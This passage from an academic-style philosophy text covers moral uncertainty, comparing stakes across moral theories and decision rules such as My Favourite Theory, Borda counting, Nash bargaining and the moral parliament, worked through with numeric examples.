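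Thomas, another character, at first believes that human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare, because humans are rational as well as able to feel. He then decides that they are equally valuable. He might now think that rationality adds nothing, which lowers the value of humans, or that animals are rational in the sense that matters, which raises the value of animals. Ursula used to think that wrong acts were ten times as wrong as wrong omissions, and now thinks they are equally wrong. Either letting people die is worse than she thought, or killing them is less bad.

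### Five differences between the theories

MacAskill and colleagues describe five differences between Sophie's two theories, which they think make sense of amplification.

The theories disagree about why it is good to save a life. On the Benthamite theory, the only reason is that it increases total welfare. On the kinship theory, the rescuer's relationship with the person is a further reason. Killing someone is therefore wrong in one way on the first theory and in two ways on the second. If reducing welfare is equally wrong on both theories, killing is worse on the kinship theory, because committing two wrongs is worse than committing only one of them. Otherwise, the single wrong on the Benthamite theory could be as serious as both wrongs on the kinship theory put together, so counting reasons isn't enough to determine how much is at stake.

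The two theories also keep different parts of Sophie's original view. The Benthamite theory keeps its treatment of strangers, and the kinship theory keeps its treatment of family. Since her original view gave family ten times the weight of strangers, ten times as much is at stake on the kinship theory. But we can't tell from the rankings which part each theory keeps, because all three views agree about choices that affect only strangers and about choices that affect only family. We have to look at the reasons behind the views to see which are shared, and then assume that a shared reason has the same strength on both theories, as Tarsney does with pleasure.

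The third difference is in the attitudes that fit each theory. If Sophie accepts the Benthamite theory, it seems fitting for her to be disappointed, because her family is no more valuable than anyone else. If she accepts the kinship theory, she might instead feel wonder and a new connection with people she has never met. These feelings may depend more on why people are valuable than on how valuable they are. Suppose she decided that relationships add nothing, but that welfare is ten times as valuable as she had thought. Her brother would then count for 10, as before. If she would still be disappointed, it would be because she has lost a special bond, since his value has not changed.

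Ursula's attitudes are better evidence of a difference in size. If she comes to think that omissions are as bad as she used to think killing was, she might be horrified at having let people die. If she instead comes to think that killing is only as bad as she used to think omissions were, she might blame killers less. She has given up the same distinction in both cases, so her attitudes seem to differ because of how serious the wrongs are. But she is still comparing her new view with her old one, so her attitudes support comparisons between theories without showing that wrongness comes in absolute amounts.

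Sophie might also have evidence that favors one theory over the other. She may find it mysterious that relationships could add value to someone's welfare, which is a doubt about reasons and counts against the kinship theory. Or she may find it abhorrent to think less of her family, which counts against the Benthamite theory. This second doubt is about size, but it assumes that we can already make sense of her family's value falling while strangers' value stays the same.

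The last difference is in what Sophie should do if she is unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 in one of the utilitarian theories and 0.8 in a theory on which breaking a promise is wrong in itself. She could give a stranger the benefit in the table by breaking a promise, which is a loss of 2 on the same scale under the second theory. If the utilitarian theory is the kinship theory, the expected gain from breaking the promise is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, so she should break it. If it is the Benthamite theory, the expected gain is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4, so she should keep it.

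This difference is purely one of size, since the theories could give different reasons and still lead to the same decision. But the sizes are inputs to the calculation, so someone who denies that the kinship theory has higher stakes will also deny that Sophie should treat it differently from the Benthamite one.

### A scale that belongs to no theory

If amplification is real, something outside the two theories' rankings must determine how large their gaps are. MacAskill and colleagues discuss several universal scale accounts, on which every theory shares one scale of choice-worthiness.

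Jacob Ross suggested that the scale comes from facts about what people should do when they are unsure. Suppose Kate has a credence of 0.8 in common-sense views about spending money and 0.2 in Singer's view that she must give much of it away. If she should give the money away, at least four times as much must be at stake on Singer's view as on the common-sense views, because 0.8 is four times 0.2. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the explanation. We think Kate should donate because the stakes seem so much higher if Singer is right.

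Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method raises a similar question about gaps within one scale. Someone who thinks that utilities only summarise a person's choices under risk could also think that "four times as much is at stake" only summarises what an unsure person should do. On that reading, Ross's account can't help us decide what the person should do. Gracely disagrees with Ross about Kate's decision and thinks she should follow the view she finds most likely, and a scale that depends on which decision is right can't settle their disagreement.

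Andrew Sepielli proposed using blame as the scale. On one version, two gaps are equal if a person would be equally disposed to blame someone for each wrong, assuming the relevant theory is true. But some people rarely blame anyone, and a demanding theory would leave others too depressed to react to anything. We could instead ask how disposed to blame they ought to be, but utilitarians think this depends on whether blaming does any good, which may have little to do with how wrong the act was.

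According to MacAskill and colleagues, the best version concerns how much blame is fitting. They object that it doesn't explain where the degrees of blame come from. We can't get them from lotteries between moral theories, because a moral theory has no objective chance of being true except 0 or 1. If we use a person's credences instead, we are asking how much blame an unsure person deserves, which brings us back to Ross's account. Comparing gaps directly would avoid probabilities, but people would have to judge how much blame fits an act on theories they don't believe.

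MacAskill and colleagues defend an account that relies on absolutism. They think an option has an amount of choice-worthiness just as, for an absolutist, a stone has an amount of mass. As in Mundy's theory of mass, these amounts exist whether or not anything has them, so they are the same whichever moral theory is true. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes an earlier version, modelled on electric charge, from MacAskill's dissertation.

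We compare two theories by comparing the amounts that options would have if each were true. In Sophie's case, the gap between helping a stranger and doing nothing is ten times as large if the kinship theory is true as if the Benthamite theory is true. The theories are possible only in the sense that Sophie can't rule them out. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different, in which case at least one of the two theories could never have been true.

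Absolutism also explains comparisons across times and possible worlds, as Bykvist argues for value in general, and this gives MacAskill and colleagues an independent reason to accept it. They add that the main reason for rejecting absolute masses is reluctance to believe in abstract properties, which would be an odd worry for someone who already believes in moral facts. But this doesn't answer Dasgupta's argument that absolute masses are undetectable and that physics can do without them, because someone who believes in moral facts can still ask whether ethics needs absolute amounts.

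The account allows for far more amplified theories than Sophie's case supports. It implies that for every positive number *k* there is a separate theory on which *k* times as much is at stake. One of these would agree with the Benthamite theory about every choice and every reason, but have stakes a million times as high. Sophie's two theories at least differ in how they explain the value of welfare. But we couldn't tell from the reasons whether we believed the Benthamite theory or its amplified version.

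Tarsney raised two objections to the account, which MacAskill and colleagues answer in notes. One is that even if options have absolute amounts of choice-worthiness, not every theory says they do. A utilitarian who is also a comparativist doesn't attribute such amounts to anything. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their account applies only on the assumption that absolutism is true, and that theories which assume comparativism may be incomparable with the rest. Anyone unsure about absolutism therefore still needs a way to deal with incomparable theories.

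For the other objection, Tarsney imagines two people with matching credences, except that each theory the first person considers is an amplified version of the one the second considers. A person's theories could all be amplified by any of infinitely many factors, so whichever factor the person has in mind is almost certain to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues accept that two people could differ in this way, but suggest that the amounts of value options actually have help determine which amounts a person's beliefs are about.

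Amplifying every theory by the same factor changes no decision, so a comparativist can say that it makes no real difference, just as doubling every mass would make none. But amplifying only one theory can change what a person should do when they are unsure which theory is true.

### What comparativists can say

A comparativist could deny that amplified theories exist and hold that a theory's unit is always arbitrary. Sophie's theories would then differ in their reasons but not in their stakes. The comparativist could still explain why Sophie is disappointed by one and not the other, but Ursula would be wrong to think that only one of her new views gives her reason to be horrified by what she has done.

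This option also makes it hard to keep natural comparisons. If the Benthamite and kinship theories don't differ in stakes, they must have the same exchange rate with Sophie's original view. But if we assume strangers matter as much as they did on the original view, her brother's value falls from 10 to 1, and if we assume her brother matters as much as he did, a stranger's value rises from 1 to 10. The comparativist has to choose between these assumptions or give up on comparing the theories.

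A second option is to treat relations between theories as basic. It might simply be a fact that a benefit to a stranger matters as much on the kinship theory as a benefit to Sophie's brother did on her original view. The kinship theory can then have higher stakes than the Benthamite one, and Sophie can make all the decisions an absolutist can. The comparativist denies only that every theory could have been amplified at once. MacAskill and colleagues argue that comparativists can't explain how amplified theories are distinct, but their argument works only if the basic relations never connect different theories.

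These relations would have to fit together as mass ratios do. Absolutists can explain this fit by the underlying amounts, but comparativists have to accept it without explanation, which Jacobs called a conspiracy in the case of mass. Comparativists would also have to give up part of the analogy with Dasgupta's view. The equivalent for mass would be a basic relation between a stone's mass in one possible world and its mass in another, and that relation would distinguish a world with doubled masses from the actual one.

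Comparativists could also ground the comparison in people's preferences. MacAskill and colleagues mention the possibility of asking who has stronger preferences, a conscientious person who fully believes the first theory or one who fully believes the second. This uses facts about people instead of abstract amounts of choice-worthiness. But we would need to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which is as controversial as comparing theories. Choices alone can't show whose preferences are stronger, because someone certain of the kinship theory and someone certain of the Benthamite theory would choose alike in every case.

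How much comfort each person gives up to avoid doing wrong may not show how much they think is at stake, because it could reflect their willpower instead of their moral views. A tendency to blame can similarly reflect someone's personality. To rule this out, we would have to assume that each person's preferences are exactly as strong as the theory makes appropriate, which requires already knowing the theory's stakes.

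In 2019 the philosopher Stefan Riedener proposed that comparisons between theories depend on how a morally uncertain person should reason. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules (2024) describes how this works for total utilitarianism and a person-affecting view, on which creating happy people doesn't make things better. If both views are about welfare, we should treat our reasons to benefit existing people as equally strong on both. But if the person-affecting view comes from Kant's ethics, we may have badly misjudged reasons unrelated to welfare, and it is harder to say what should stay the same across the two views. This approach suits Sophie, who starts from a definite view and revises it. But two people who start from different views could reach different comparisons between the same theories, so comparisons would no longer depend only on the theories.

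### Two elephants and a human

Uncertainty about exchange rates leads to a puzzle like this one about money. Someone puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another, and you pick one at random. The other envelope is equally likely to contain twice as much as yours or half as much, so it seems to be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much on average. If so, you should switch. But if you had picked the other envelope, the same reasoning would have led you to switch to this one.

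When the envelopes contain $10 and $20, switching gains you $10 if you hold the smaller amount and loses you $10 if you hold the larger, so it makes no difference on average. The argument for switching fails because its unit is the amount in your envelope, which is $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

Now suppose that a unit on theory B is equally likely to be worth 4 units on theory A or a quarter of a unit. Its average value is

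0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.125

units on theory A. But a unit on theory A is then equally likely to be worth a quarter of a unit on theory B or 4 units, so its average value is also 2.125 units on theory B. Each theory's unit seems to be worth more than twice the other's.

Brian Tomasik's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering) describes a choice between saving two elephants and saving one human from the same pain. On one theory, every individual counts equally. On the other, individuals count in proportion to the number of neurons in their brains. The example assumes that elephants have about a quarter as many neurons as humans, an outdated estimate that Tomasik keeps for the example. We have a credence of 0.5 in each theory.

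If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 on the first theory and 0.5 on the second. The average is 1.25, so we should help the elephants. But if helping the elephants is worth 1, helping the human is worth 0.5 on the first theory and 2 on the second, so we should help the human. Under Lockhart's equal-range rule, the two options tie.

Tomasik thinks there is no puzzle if we have only one theory and are unsure about the facts. Suppose we value pleasure by how fast neurons fire in certain parts of the brain. We have measured this in humans and called the result 1, but we think the two elephants together are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2. Their expected value is then 1.25. If we had planned to help the human, we would gain 0.25 on average by switching to the elephants and lose 0.25 by switching back.

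Tomasik thinks the problem has no solution when there are two theories. If we multiply every score on the brain-size theory by 1,000, a utilitarian who is certain of that theory will behave as before. But for someone unsure which of the two theories is true, the expected value of helping the human becomes 500.5, and that of helping the elephants becomes 251. Tomasik infers that the original and multiplied theories are equivalent, so no multiplier is correct. He thus denies amplification, for the same reason that led some philosophers to say that a theory's unit is arbitrary.

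In another of his examples, we judge the life of Jim, who had a mostly pleasant childhood and died painfully of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian values his happiness at 10 and his suffering at −1, for a total of 9. A negative utilitarian, who gives more weight to suffering, thinks the suffering was ten times as important as the happiness. If the two agree on the value of his happiness, the negative utilitarian's scores are 10 and −100, and with equal credence in each theory, Jim's life has an expected value of −40.5. If they agree on the value of his suffering, the scores are 0.1 and −1, and the expected value is 4.05. These two versions of negative utilitarianism are related as Sophie's theories are, except that the first has stakes 100 times as high as the second.

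### How a common scale removes the puzzle

If the units of theories A and B have sizes on a common scale, we can average those sizes instead of the exchange rates. This table gives three ways in which a unit of B could be worth 4 units of A in one case and a quarter of a unit in another, equally likely, case:

| What is fixed | Size of A's unit | Size of B's unit | Average for A | Average for B |
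|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's unit | 1 or 1 | 4 or 0.25 | 1 | 2.125 |
| B's unit | 0.25 or 4 | 1 or 1 | 2.125 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 or 2 | 2 or 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The exchange rates are the same in every row, but the averages differ. If we give both theories equal credence, a one-unit gain on B matters more than a one-unit gain on A in the first row, less in the second, and the same in the third. Each row gives a single answer, and multiplying every size in the row by 1,000 doesn't change it. The paradox came from using the first two rows at once.

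Averaging the exchange rates fails because it doesn't give more weight to the cases in which the first unit is larger. If *a* and *b* are the sizes of the two units, the number we need is the average of *b* divided by the average of *a*. This equals the average exchange rate when we weight each rate by *a*. In the third row, the rate of 4 gets a weight of 0.5 and the rate of 0.25 gets a weight of 2, so the weighted average is (4 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2)/2.5 = 1.

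Both an absolutist and a comparativist who accepts basic relations between theories can say that one of the rows correctly describes what we believe about the amounts at stake. To choose a row, we need to know how A's unit in the first case compares with A's unit in the second, which is a relation. So the puzzle gives us a reason to want a common scale, but not to prefer an absolutist explanation of it.

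### Finding a theory's place on the scale

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish what makes a comparison true from how we could know it. On the second question, they say that since every amplification is a different theory, we should judge how likely each one is as we would any moral theory, by considering particular cases and general arguments.

They also think we should change our beliefs no more than new arguments require. If Sophie became impartial because it is simpler to ignore relationships, she should favour the Benthamite theory. If she did so because it seemed arbitrary that she is related to some people and not others, she should favour the kinship theory. She has no reason in either case to think that a stranger's welfare is a million times as valuable as she used to believe. This is sensible advice for Sophie, but it relies on her having an earlier view to adjust, which someone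 who has always been an impartial utilitarian does not have.

Arguments about a theory's reasons can also favour one amplification over another. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel objected that utilitarianism gives people no rights, and so none of the dignity that comes with rights. MacAskill and colleagues reply that another version of utilitarianism recommends the same acts but gives people rights not to be killed and equally strong rights to be saved. People have that dignity on this version, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

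For theories with less in common, they recommend dividing our credence among many amplifications. We may not know how prioritarianism compares with utilitarianism, but we can be confident that it doesn't place a million times as much value on a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country as utilitarianism does. They think even a rough distribution of credence is enough to calculate expected choice-worthiness.

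The result depends heavily on how we treat the extreme versions. Suppose 99.999% of our credence in prioritarianism goes to a version that values this year of life as much as utilitarianism does, and 0.001% goes to the version with a multiplier of a million. The average multiplier is then about 11, and the version we nearly ruled out contributes 10 of it. If our credence only halves each time the multiplier doubles, the average is infinite, because every version contributes the same amount and there is no largest version. For the average to be finite, our credence has to fall faster than the multiplier rises, and we have no obvious way to check that it falls fast enough.

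The two-envelopes problem also returns if we describe our uncertainty only as a distribution of exchange rates. We use the first row of the table when we keep utilitarianism fixed and average the prioritarian multipliers, and the second when we keep prioritarianism fixed and vary utilitarianism.

St. Jules argues that we know which row to use for questions about animals. Our idea of suffering comes from our own experience, and how bad a pain seems to us doesn't depend on our theory of what produces it. If we learned that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, a headache would be just as bad. He concludes that we should keep the value of human experience fixed and ask to what extent other animals have something similar. He compares this to discovering that ice is a form of water, which would show us that the world has more water than we thought but wouldn't change how much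 is in a glass of water.

Whether we fix the value of a human or a chicken can change which we should help. St. Jules discusses a 2018 example from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, in which a chicken's interests are equally likely to count 1% as much as a human's or not at all. If we fix the value of a human, a chicken has an expected weight of 0.5%, so helping 1,000 humans is better than helping 100,000 chickens but worse than helping 300,000. If we fix the value of a chicken instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and humans take priority almost regardless of the probabilities. St. Jules adds that this second method fails if chickens might have no moral value, because it requires dividing by zero.

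His proposal is convincing if we are sure what makes suffering bad and unsure only whether chickens suffer as we do, because that is uncertainty about facts. It is less convincing in the case of Thomas, who thought that human welfare had extra value because humans are rational. If Thomas decides that rationality adds nothing, he may have to conclude that his own pain matters less than he believed, even though it feels the same. Tomasik likewise treats the importance of brain size as partly a moral question, and his two theories could disagree about the value of a human's pain.

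Even human experience doesn't provide a single fixed point for comparison. St. Jules considers someone who is unsure whether a certain unpleasant feeling matters twice as much as a certain frustrated preference or half as much. Whichever value we fix, the other is 1.25 times as large on average. He suggests doing the calculation separately from each starting point and combining the results by a method that doesn't need a common unit. A chicken may get a similar weight each time, because almost every starting point comes from human experience.

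Beings with different experiences would choose different starting points. St. Jules imagines intelligent aliens with their own form of suffering, who agree with us about the probability of each exchange rate between their suffering and ours. If the possible rates were 4 and 1/4, each equally likely, each side would value the other's suffering at 2.125 times its own and so give it priority. He accepts this result because neither side knows what the other's suffering is like and each directly values its own. But if human and alien suffering have definite sizes on a common scale, each side is using its own experience as a unit without knowing how large that unit is.

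## Decision rules that need no fact about relative size

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right still has to act, even if nobody can say how the stakes of one theory compare with those of another. Some of the rules philosophers have proposed for this situation ignore the sizes of differences in value. Others use the sizes within each theory and rely on a procedure to set how much each theory counts.

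### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, tells people to choose an option that is permissible on the theory in which they have the most credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply it to Kira, who is ordering dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the lentil curry least, and she divides her credence among four views:

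| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Kira's favourite theory is the one about human welfare, so she should order the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that doing so is wrong. Under a related rule, My Favourite Option, she should choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%.

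Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argue in *In defence of my favourite theory* that My Favourite Theory leads to consistent choices over time without comparing values across theories. They think its main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way to make such comparisons or expose people to moral versions of a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave someone worse off. My Favourite Option is open to the money pump objection because it produces the same cycles as narrow variance voting when three theories rank three options in rotation.

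The main objection is that the rule depends on how we count theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in egoism. If utilitarianism comes in ten versions that this person finds equally plausible, each version gets 0.09 and egoism has the highest credence. The rule may then require an act that the person is 90% sure is wrong. We could count two versions as one theory if they never disagree about a choice this person will face, but ten versions that disagree about a single remote choice would still count as ten theories.

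In 2022 Gustafsson raised doubts about My Favourite Theory, one reason being that credences change. Suppose a woman is about to read a book that is equally likely to leave her slightly favouring theory 1 or theory 2. She will then choose among three options: one that scores 10 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, one that scores 0 and 10, and a compromise that scores 9 on both. She can expect a score of 5 on each theory if she plans to follow whichever one she favours after reading, but 9 on each if she plans to choose the compromise. My Favourite Theory therefore leads her to act on a plan that is worse on both theories. She could commit to a plan before reading, but then she might have to act against the theory she later finds most credible.

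### Counting ranks

The Borda rule comes from voting theory, and MacAskill and colleagues use it for moral theories that only rank options. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We multiply each score by our credence in the theory and add up the results.

Suppose a trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. Option A is to do nothing, option B is to divert the trolley so that it kills one person, and option C is to push a large man into its path. The credences here are percentages:

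| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: B is best, then C, then A | 30 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strict Kantian theory: A is best, and B and C are equally bad | 50 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Milder Kantian theory: B is best, then A, then C | 20 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Weighted total | | 40 | 50 | −90 |

The utilitarian ranks C below B because pushing the man would also distress the witnesses. The Borda rule recommends B, while My Favourite Theory recommends A.

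The rule seems to reintroduce sizes by spacing the places in a ranking equally, as GOPO does with rewards. A defender can answer that the numbers count victories over other options and don't measure how far apart the options are. But giving a victory on one theory the same weight as a victory on another, when credence in the two is equal, is still a decision about how much influence each theory has, and neither theory's ranking determines that.

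A stronger objection is that C affects the choice between A and B. Without C, A and B tie at 0. If the credences were 29, 51 and 20, A would beat B by 2 to −2 without C, but adding C would make B win by 47 to 44. It is strange that adding C should help B, since B is at least as good as C on all three theories.

A defender of the Borda rule can reply with Arrow's theorem. If we treat theories as voters, a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must either let third options affect how two others are ranked or make one theory a dictator, as My Favourite Theory does. The defender can say that some dependence on third options is reasonable if it lets more than one theory influence the ranking. The dependence is harder to accept when it comes from listing one option several times. To avoid it, the rule needs a measure over options, as variance voting does.

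### Bargaining between theories

Unlike these two rules, bargaining theory uses information about how much better one option is than another on a single theory. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) begin with donors who want to divide their money among charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend them. But a donor torn between total utilitarianism and the view that having children is wrong might give half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme. The effects would cancel out, although both theories rank funding malaria bed nets above having no effect. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest imagining that representatives of the theories coordinate their actions.

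The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution to bargaining problems, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, adapt it to moral theories. Let *uᵢ*(A) be the score of option A on theory *i*, *pᵢ* our credence in that theory, and *dᵢ* its score at the disagreement point, which stands for what happens if the bargaining fails. Among the options that no theory ranks below the disagreement point, we choose the one with the highest product

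Π (*uᵢ*(A) − *dᵢ*)^*pᵢ*.

Changing a theory's zero point doesn't affect the product, because we subtract *dᵢ*. Multiplying its scores by *k* multiplies every option's product by *k*^*pᵢ*, so the ranking stays the same.

A variant of a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows the effect. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A of a flooding mine and 20 canaries in shaft B. If we block one shaft, we save the animals in it and lose the others. If we block neither, five giraffes and 11 canaries survive, and if we partly block both, all the animals die. We are equally confident in Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and in Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

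| Choice | Singer | Kagan, giraffe = 1 | Kagan, canary = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Block neither | 16 | 7.75 | 31 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If giraffes count the same on both theories, blocking B has the highest expected choice-worthiness, at 12.5. If canaries count the same on both, blocking A has the highest, at 25. Under bargaining, with partly blocking both shafts as the disagreement point, we should block neither shaft in either case. If Kagan's scale counts a giraffe as 1, the products are 10 for blocking A, 10 for blocking B and about 11.1 for blocking neither. Counting a canary as 1 instead doubles all three products, so blocking neither still has the largest.

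Moral theories don't really negotiate, so no fact about the world tells us where the disagreement point is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available score on each theory, the expected result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, or something fixed in advance, such as doing nothing. The choice can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, Abdullah has four grant applications, which he judges by two forms of utilitarianism:

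| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments. If Abdullah ignores them, the worst scores are 10 and 0. With equal credences, leaving out the exponents doesn't change the ranking, so eradication gets 5 × 9 = 45, and cash and leaflets both get 0. If he includes the rat experiments, the worst scores are −50 and 0. Cash then gets 60 × 10 = 600 and eradication gets 65 × 9 = 585, so cash wins because the list includes an application he would never approve. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take cases like this as a reason to set the disagreement point without any option that is worse than another on some theory and better on none.

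The disagreement point therefore largely sets the rate at which points on one theory trade against points on another. For small changes near a given option, one more point on theory *i* counts *pᵢ*/(*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*). Near eradication, lowering the first theory's disagreement score from 10 to −50 raises its gain from 5 to 65, so each further point on that theory counts a thirteenth as much as before. The rule doesn't require any prior fact about how the two theories compare, but whoever chooses the disagreement point influences how much each theory's points count.

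A badly chosen disagreement point can let a theory with 1% credence determine the decision. Suppose the theory with 99% credence scores two options 1 and 0, and the other theory scores them 0 and 1. If disagreement scores −1,000 on the likelier theory and 0 on the other, the product is 0 for the first option and about 933 for the second. The imagined representative of the likelier theory has so much to lose from disagreement that she accepts almost any deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether realistic cases meet the conditions for such a result.

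Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two objections of their own. One concerns donors who want to split a fund between poverty and animal welfare. If each extra dollar does equal good, bargaining can recommend the split, but it then ranks splitting equal to tossing a weighted coin for the whole fund, since the two have the same expected value on each theory. Few people who want to split the fund would be just as happy with the coin. If many donors tossed coins, the money would end up divided anyway, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think we should settle what a single person ought to do before relying on how many people act.

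They also show that the result depends on how we group decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in total utilitarianism, which treats the donation as far more important than the killing, and common-sense morality, which does the opposite. If she makes the decisions separately, with the worst score on each theory as the disagreement point, bargaining tells her to toss a fair coin for each. If she makes them together, the scores are:

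| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

She should now let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly the best combination on both theories. A defender can say people should always consider their decisions together, but nobody can list all the decisions of a lifetime, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Maximising expected choice-worthiness avoids this problem whenever the two issues are independent under both theories.

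In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one way of maximising expected choice-worthiness. The later version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open whether bargaining is better or worse than maximising expected choice-worthiness with a structural rule.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) earlier described a parliament of moral theories, though he called it a metaphor and admitted it was "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord fill in some details. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises, and then each casts one vote. They believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins. The false belief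 gives a majority a reason to bargain with even small groups, while the real procedure prevents an option with hardly any support from winning by luck.

Newberry and Ord expect 100 delegates choosing Kira's dinner to settle on the lentil curry, because no group objects to it strongly. But 90 of them could plausibly agree on linguine instead and outvote the ten who care about clams. The 40 delegates for human welfare prefer linguine to curry, the 30 for vertebrates think linguine is best, and the 20 who oppose pork accept either. To predict the outcome, we would have to know how large the differences are within each theory and how the delegates negotiate.

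The votes also set a kind of exchange rate between theories, since each percentage point of credence provides one vote. Delegates choose how to use their votes by comparing stakes within their own theory, so multiplying every number in that theory by a thousand wouldn't change their trades. Similarly, a stamp collector and a wine collector can trade using money, but the price doesn't show that they value their purchases equally. The parliament therefore doesn't need to compare the size of stakes across theories, provided we accept that theories with equal credence should have equal voting power.

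Like My Favourite Option, the parliament can produce cycles when it considers options in pairs. Separate votes can also lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. Newberry and Ord reply that these problems shrink as a single vote covers more decisions, but they accept that a vote on a whole life would give no practical guidance. They also cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices. If Beckstead is right, we have to accept the parliament's inconsistency to prevent unlikely theories with enormous stakes from determining its decisions.

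### Values under a general description

Jennifer Carr's 2020 proposal keeps expected value but does not calculate it theory by theory. Carr suggests that we estimate an option's value under a general description, as whatever value it has on the correct moral theory, just as we can estimate the weight of a sealed box without listing everything that might be inside it.

Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house, but her lonely uncle wants her to visit. She thinks two hypotheses about the correct values are equally likely. On the first, keeping the promise is worth 6 and visiting is worth 1. On the second, keeping the promise is worth 2 and visiting is worth 9. Keeping the promise has an expected value of 4 and visiting has an expected value of 5, so she should visit her uncle.

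The difficulty is defining the unit. Suppose she defined it as the correct value of sparing a stranger a headache, and she thinks feeding a hungry child is worth sparing one headache on the first hypothesis and three on the second. If she uses feeding the child as the unit instead, the values on the second hypothesis fall to 2/3 and 3. The promise now has an expected value of about 3.3 and the visit 2, so she should keep her promise. This is the two-envelopes problem again. A general description lets her stop thinking about theories, but she still needs a unit that has the same size on both hypotheses.

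Aboodi thinks a shared unit is hard to justify when the uncertainty comes from trusting different experts or disagreeing with equally well-informed people, because the people involved may have used different units. A shared unit is easier to justify for Inti, who built both hypotheses about eating fish from her own intuitions.

This defence makes Carr's proposal usable but less distinctive. Aboodi points out that if Inti thought of each hypothesis as a moral theory, her comparison would be just as well justified. Her justification comes from how she formed the hypotheses, so the people who can follow Carr's proposal may be the same people who could have compared theories directly.

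### Comparisons that result from deliberation

On Stefan Riedener's constructivist view, comparisons between theories have sizes, but these don't exist before anyone reasons about what to do. The comparisons are whatever an ideal deliberation would produce by following norms for forming and revising beliefs, such as changing them no more than necessary.

Suppose a woman was certain of a person-affecting view and now has a credence of 0.3 in total utilitarianism. She can fund a treatment that gives existing people 10 more years of life, or a programme that leads to new people living 40 happy years. If a unit on total utilitarianism is worth *k* units on her old view, the treatment is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10*k* = 7 + 3*k*, and the programme is worth 0.3 × 40*k* = 12*k*. The programme is better if *k* is above about 0.78. Her reasons for taking total utilitarianism seriously gave her no reason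 to change how much a year of life matters for someone who already exists. If she deliberated ideally, she would therefore set *k* at 1, which makes the programme worth 12 units and the treatment 10, so she should fund the programme.

One could object that this gets the explanation backwards, as MacAskill and colleagues said of Jacob Ross's account. We want to know the stakes to decide what she should do, but Riedener seems to derive the stakes from what she should do. He can reply that the norms of deliberation aren't about stakes. The advice to revise beliefs as little as possible applies to beliefs about anything, so we can use it to compare the stakes without assuming the comparison in advance.

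The reply relies heavily on the woman's earlier beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether merely having a belief is a reason to keep it. If people have some ability, however fallible, to recognise moral truths, their existing beliefs are evidence and deserve some protection. This reason for keeping a belief is weaker for someone who adopted a moral view by accident or under pressure.

### What each rule assumes

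The table below compares these rules with the others that combine theories, people or rewards. For people and rewards, the columns about theories refer to differences within and between people's scales or reward signals. "Set" means that the rule or its user fixes how much differences count against each other, and that this weighting is not meant to reflect a fact about their relative size. The last column assumes that comparativism is true, and for some rules the answer there depends on whether the basic relations include any that connect different theories.

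| Rule | Order | Differences within a theory | Differences across theories | Absolute amounts | If comparativism is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Yes, for the best options | No | No | No | No change |
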